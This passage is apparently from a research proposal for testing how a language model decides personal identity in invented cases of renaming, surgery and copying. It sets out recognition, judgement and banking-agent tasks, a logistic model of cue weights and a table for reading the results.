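
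The people should be invented, so that the model has no earlier knowledge of them. Each would have a name, photographs, a record of movements and a diary. After learning about them from ordinary records, in which all the cues agree, the model would face cases of renaming, surgery and copying:

- **Recognition:** The model receives a new photograph and diary entry and has to add them to one of two existing files. The instructions don't mention identity or copies.
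- **Stated judgement:** The researchers ask which woman, if either, is the individual who entered the scanner, and allow "both" and "neither". They avoid the phrase "the same person", which, as Schwenkler and colleagues explain, can mean mere similarity.
- **Action:** The model works as an agent in a simulated bank and has to decide who may use Ana's account. Mistakes in either direction cost the same.

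For choices between the two women, the researchers could estimate each cue's weight w in each task from

log odds of choosing the original = w_name·x_name + w_face·x_face + w_path·x_path + w_memory·x_memory

Here x is 1 if the cue favours the original, −1 if it favours the copy and 0 if it fits both equally. Just after Ana's scan, the sum is −w_name + w_face + w_path. One case can't separate the three weights, so the set needs cases with other combinations of cues, such as an original with a new face. The formula also leaves out the rule against branching, under which the verdict about a copy depends on whether the original survives. Some versions should have the original die in the scanner to test for that rule.

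The researchers would vary the strength of each cue and repeat the cases with a warning about the winning cue, for example that a clerk has mixed up the names. The main patterns would mean different things:

| Recognition follows | Judgement follows | Action follows | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, despite the warning | Name, despite the warning | Name, despite the warning | The name works as the model's criterion |
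| Name, then memories after the warning | Same | Same | The name is evidence, and memories can overrule it |
| Name | Memories | Name | The model states a criterion that it doesn't apply |
| Name | Memories | Memories | The name guides quick sorting, while memories guide judgement and action |
| Face | Memories | Name | The model has no single person concept |
| Varies with cue strength | Varies in the same way | Varies in the same way | The model weighs the cues together, and no single one is decisive |

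The fourth pattern needs a follow-up, because the sorting task may have contained no sign that the name could be unreliable. If the model sorts by memories after the warning, one concept could explain all three results. If it still sorts by name, recognition probably works separately from judgement and action.

With an open-weight model, researchers could also suppress the features that represent the diary entries and run the three tasks again. If the model's judgements about Ana changed but its decisions about who could use her account did not, the diary would be affecting only the judgements.
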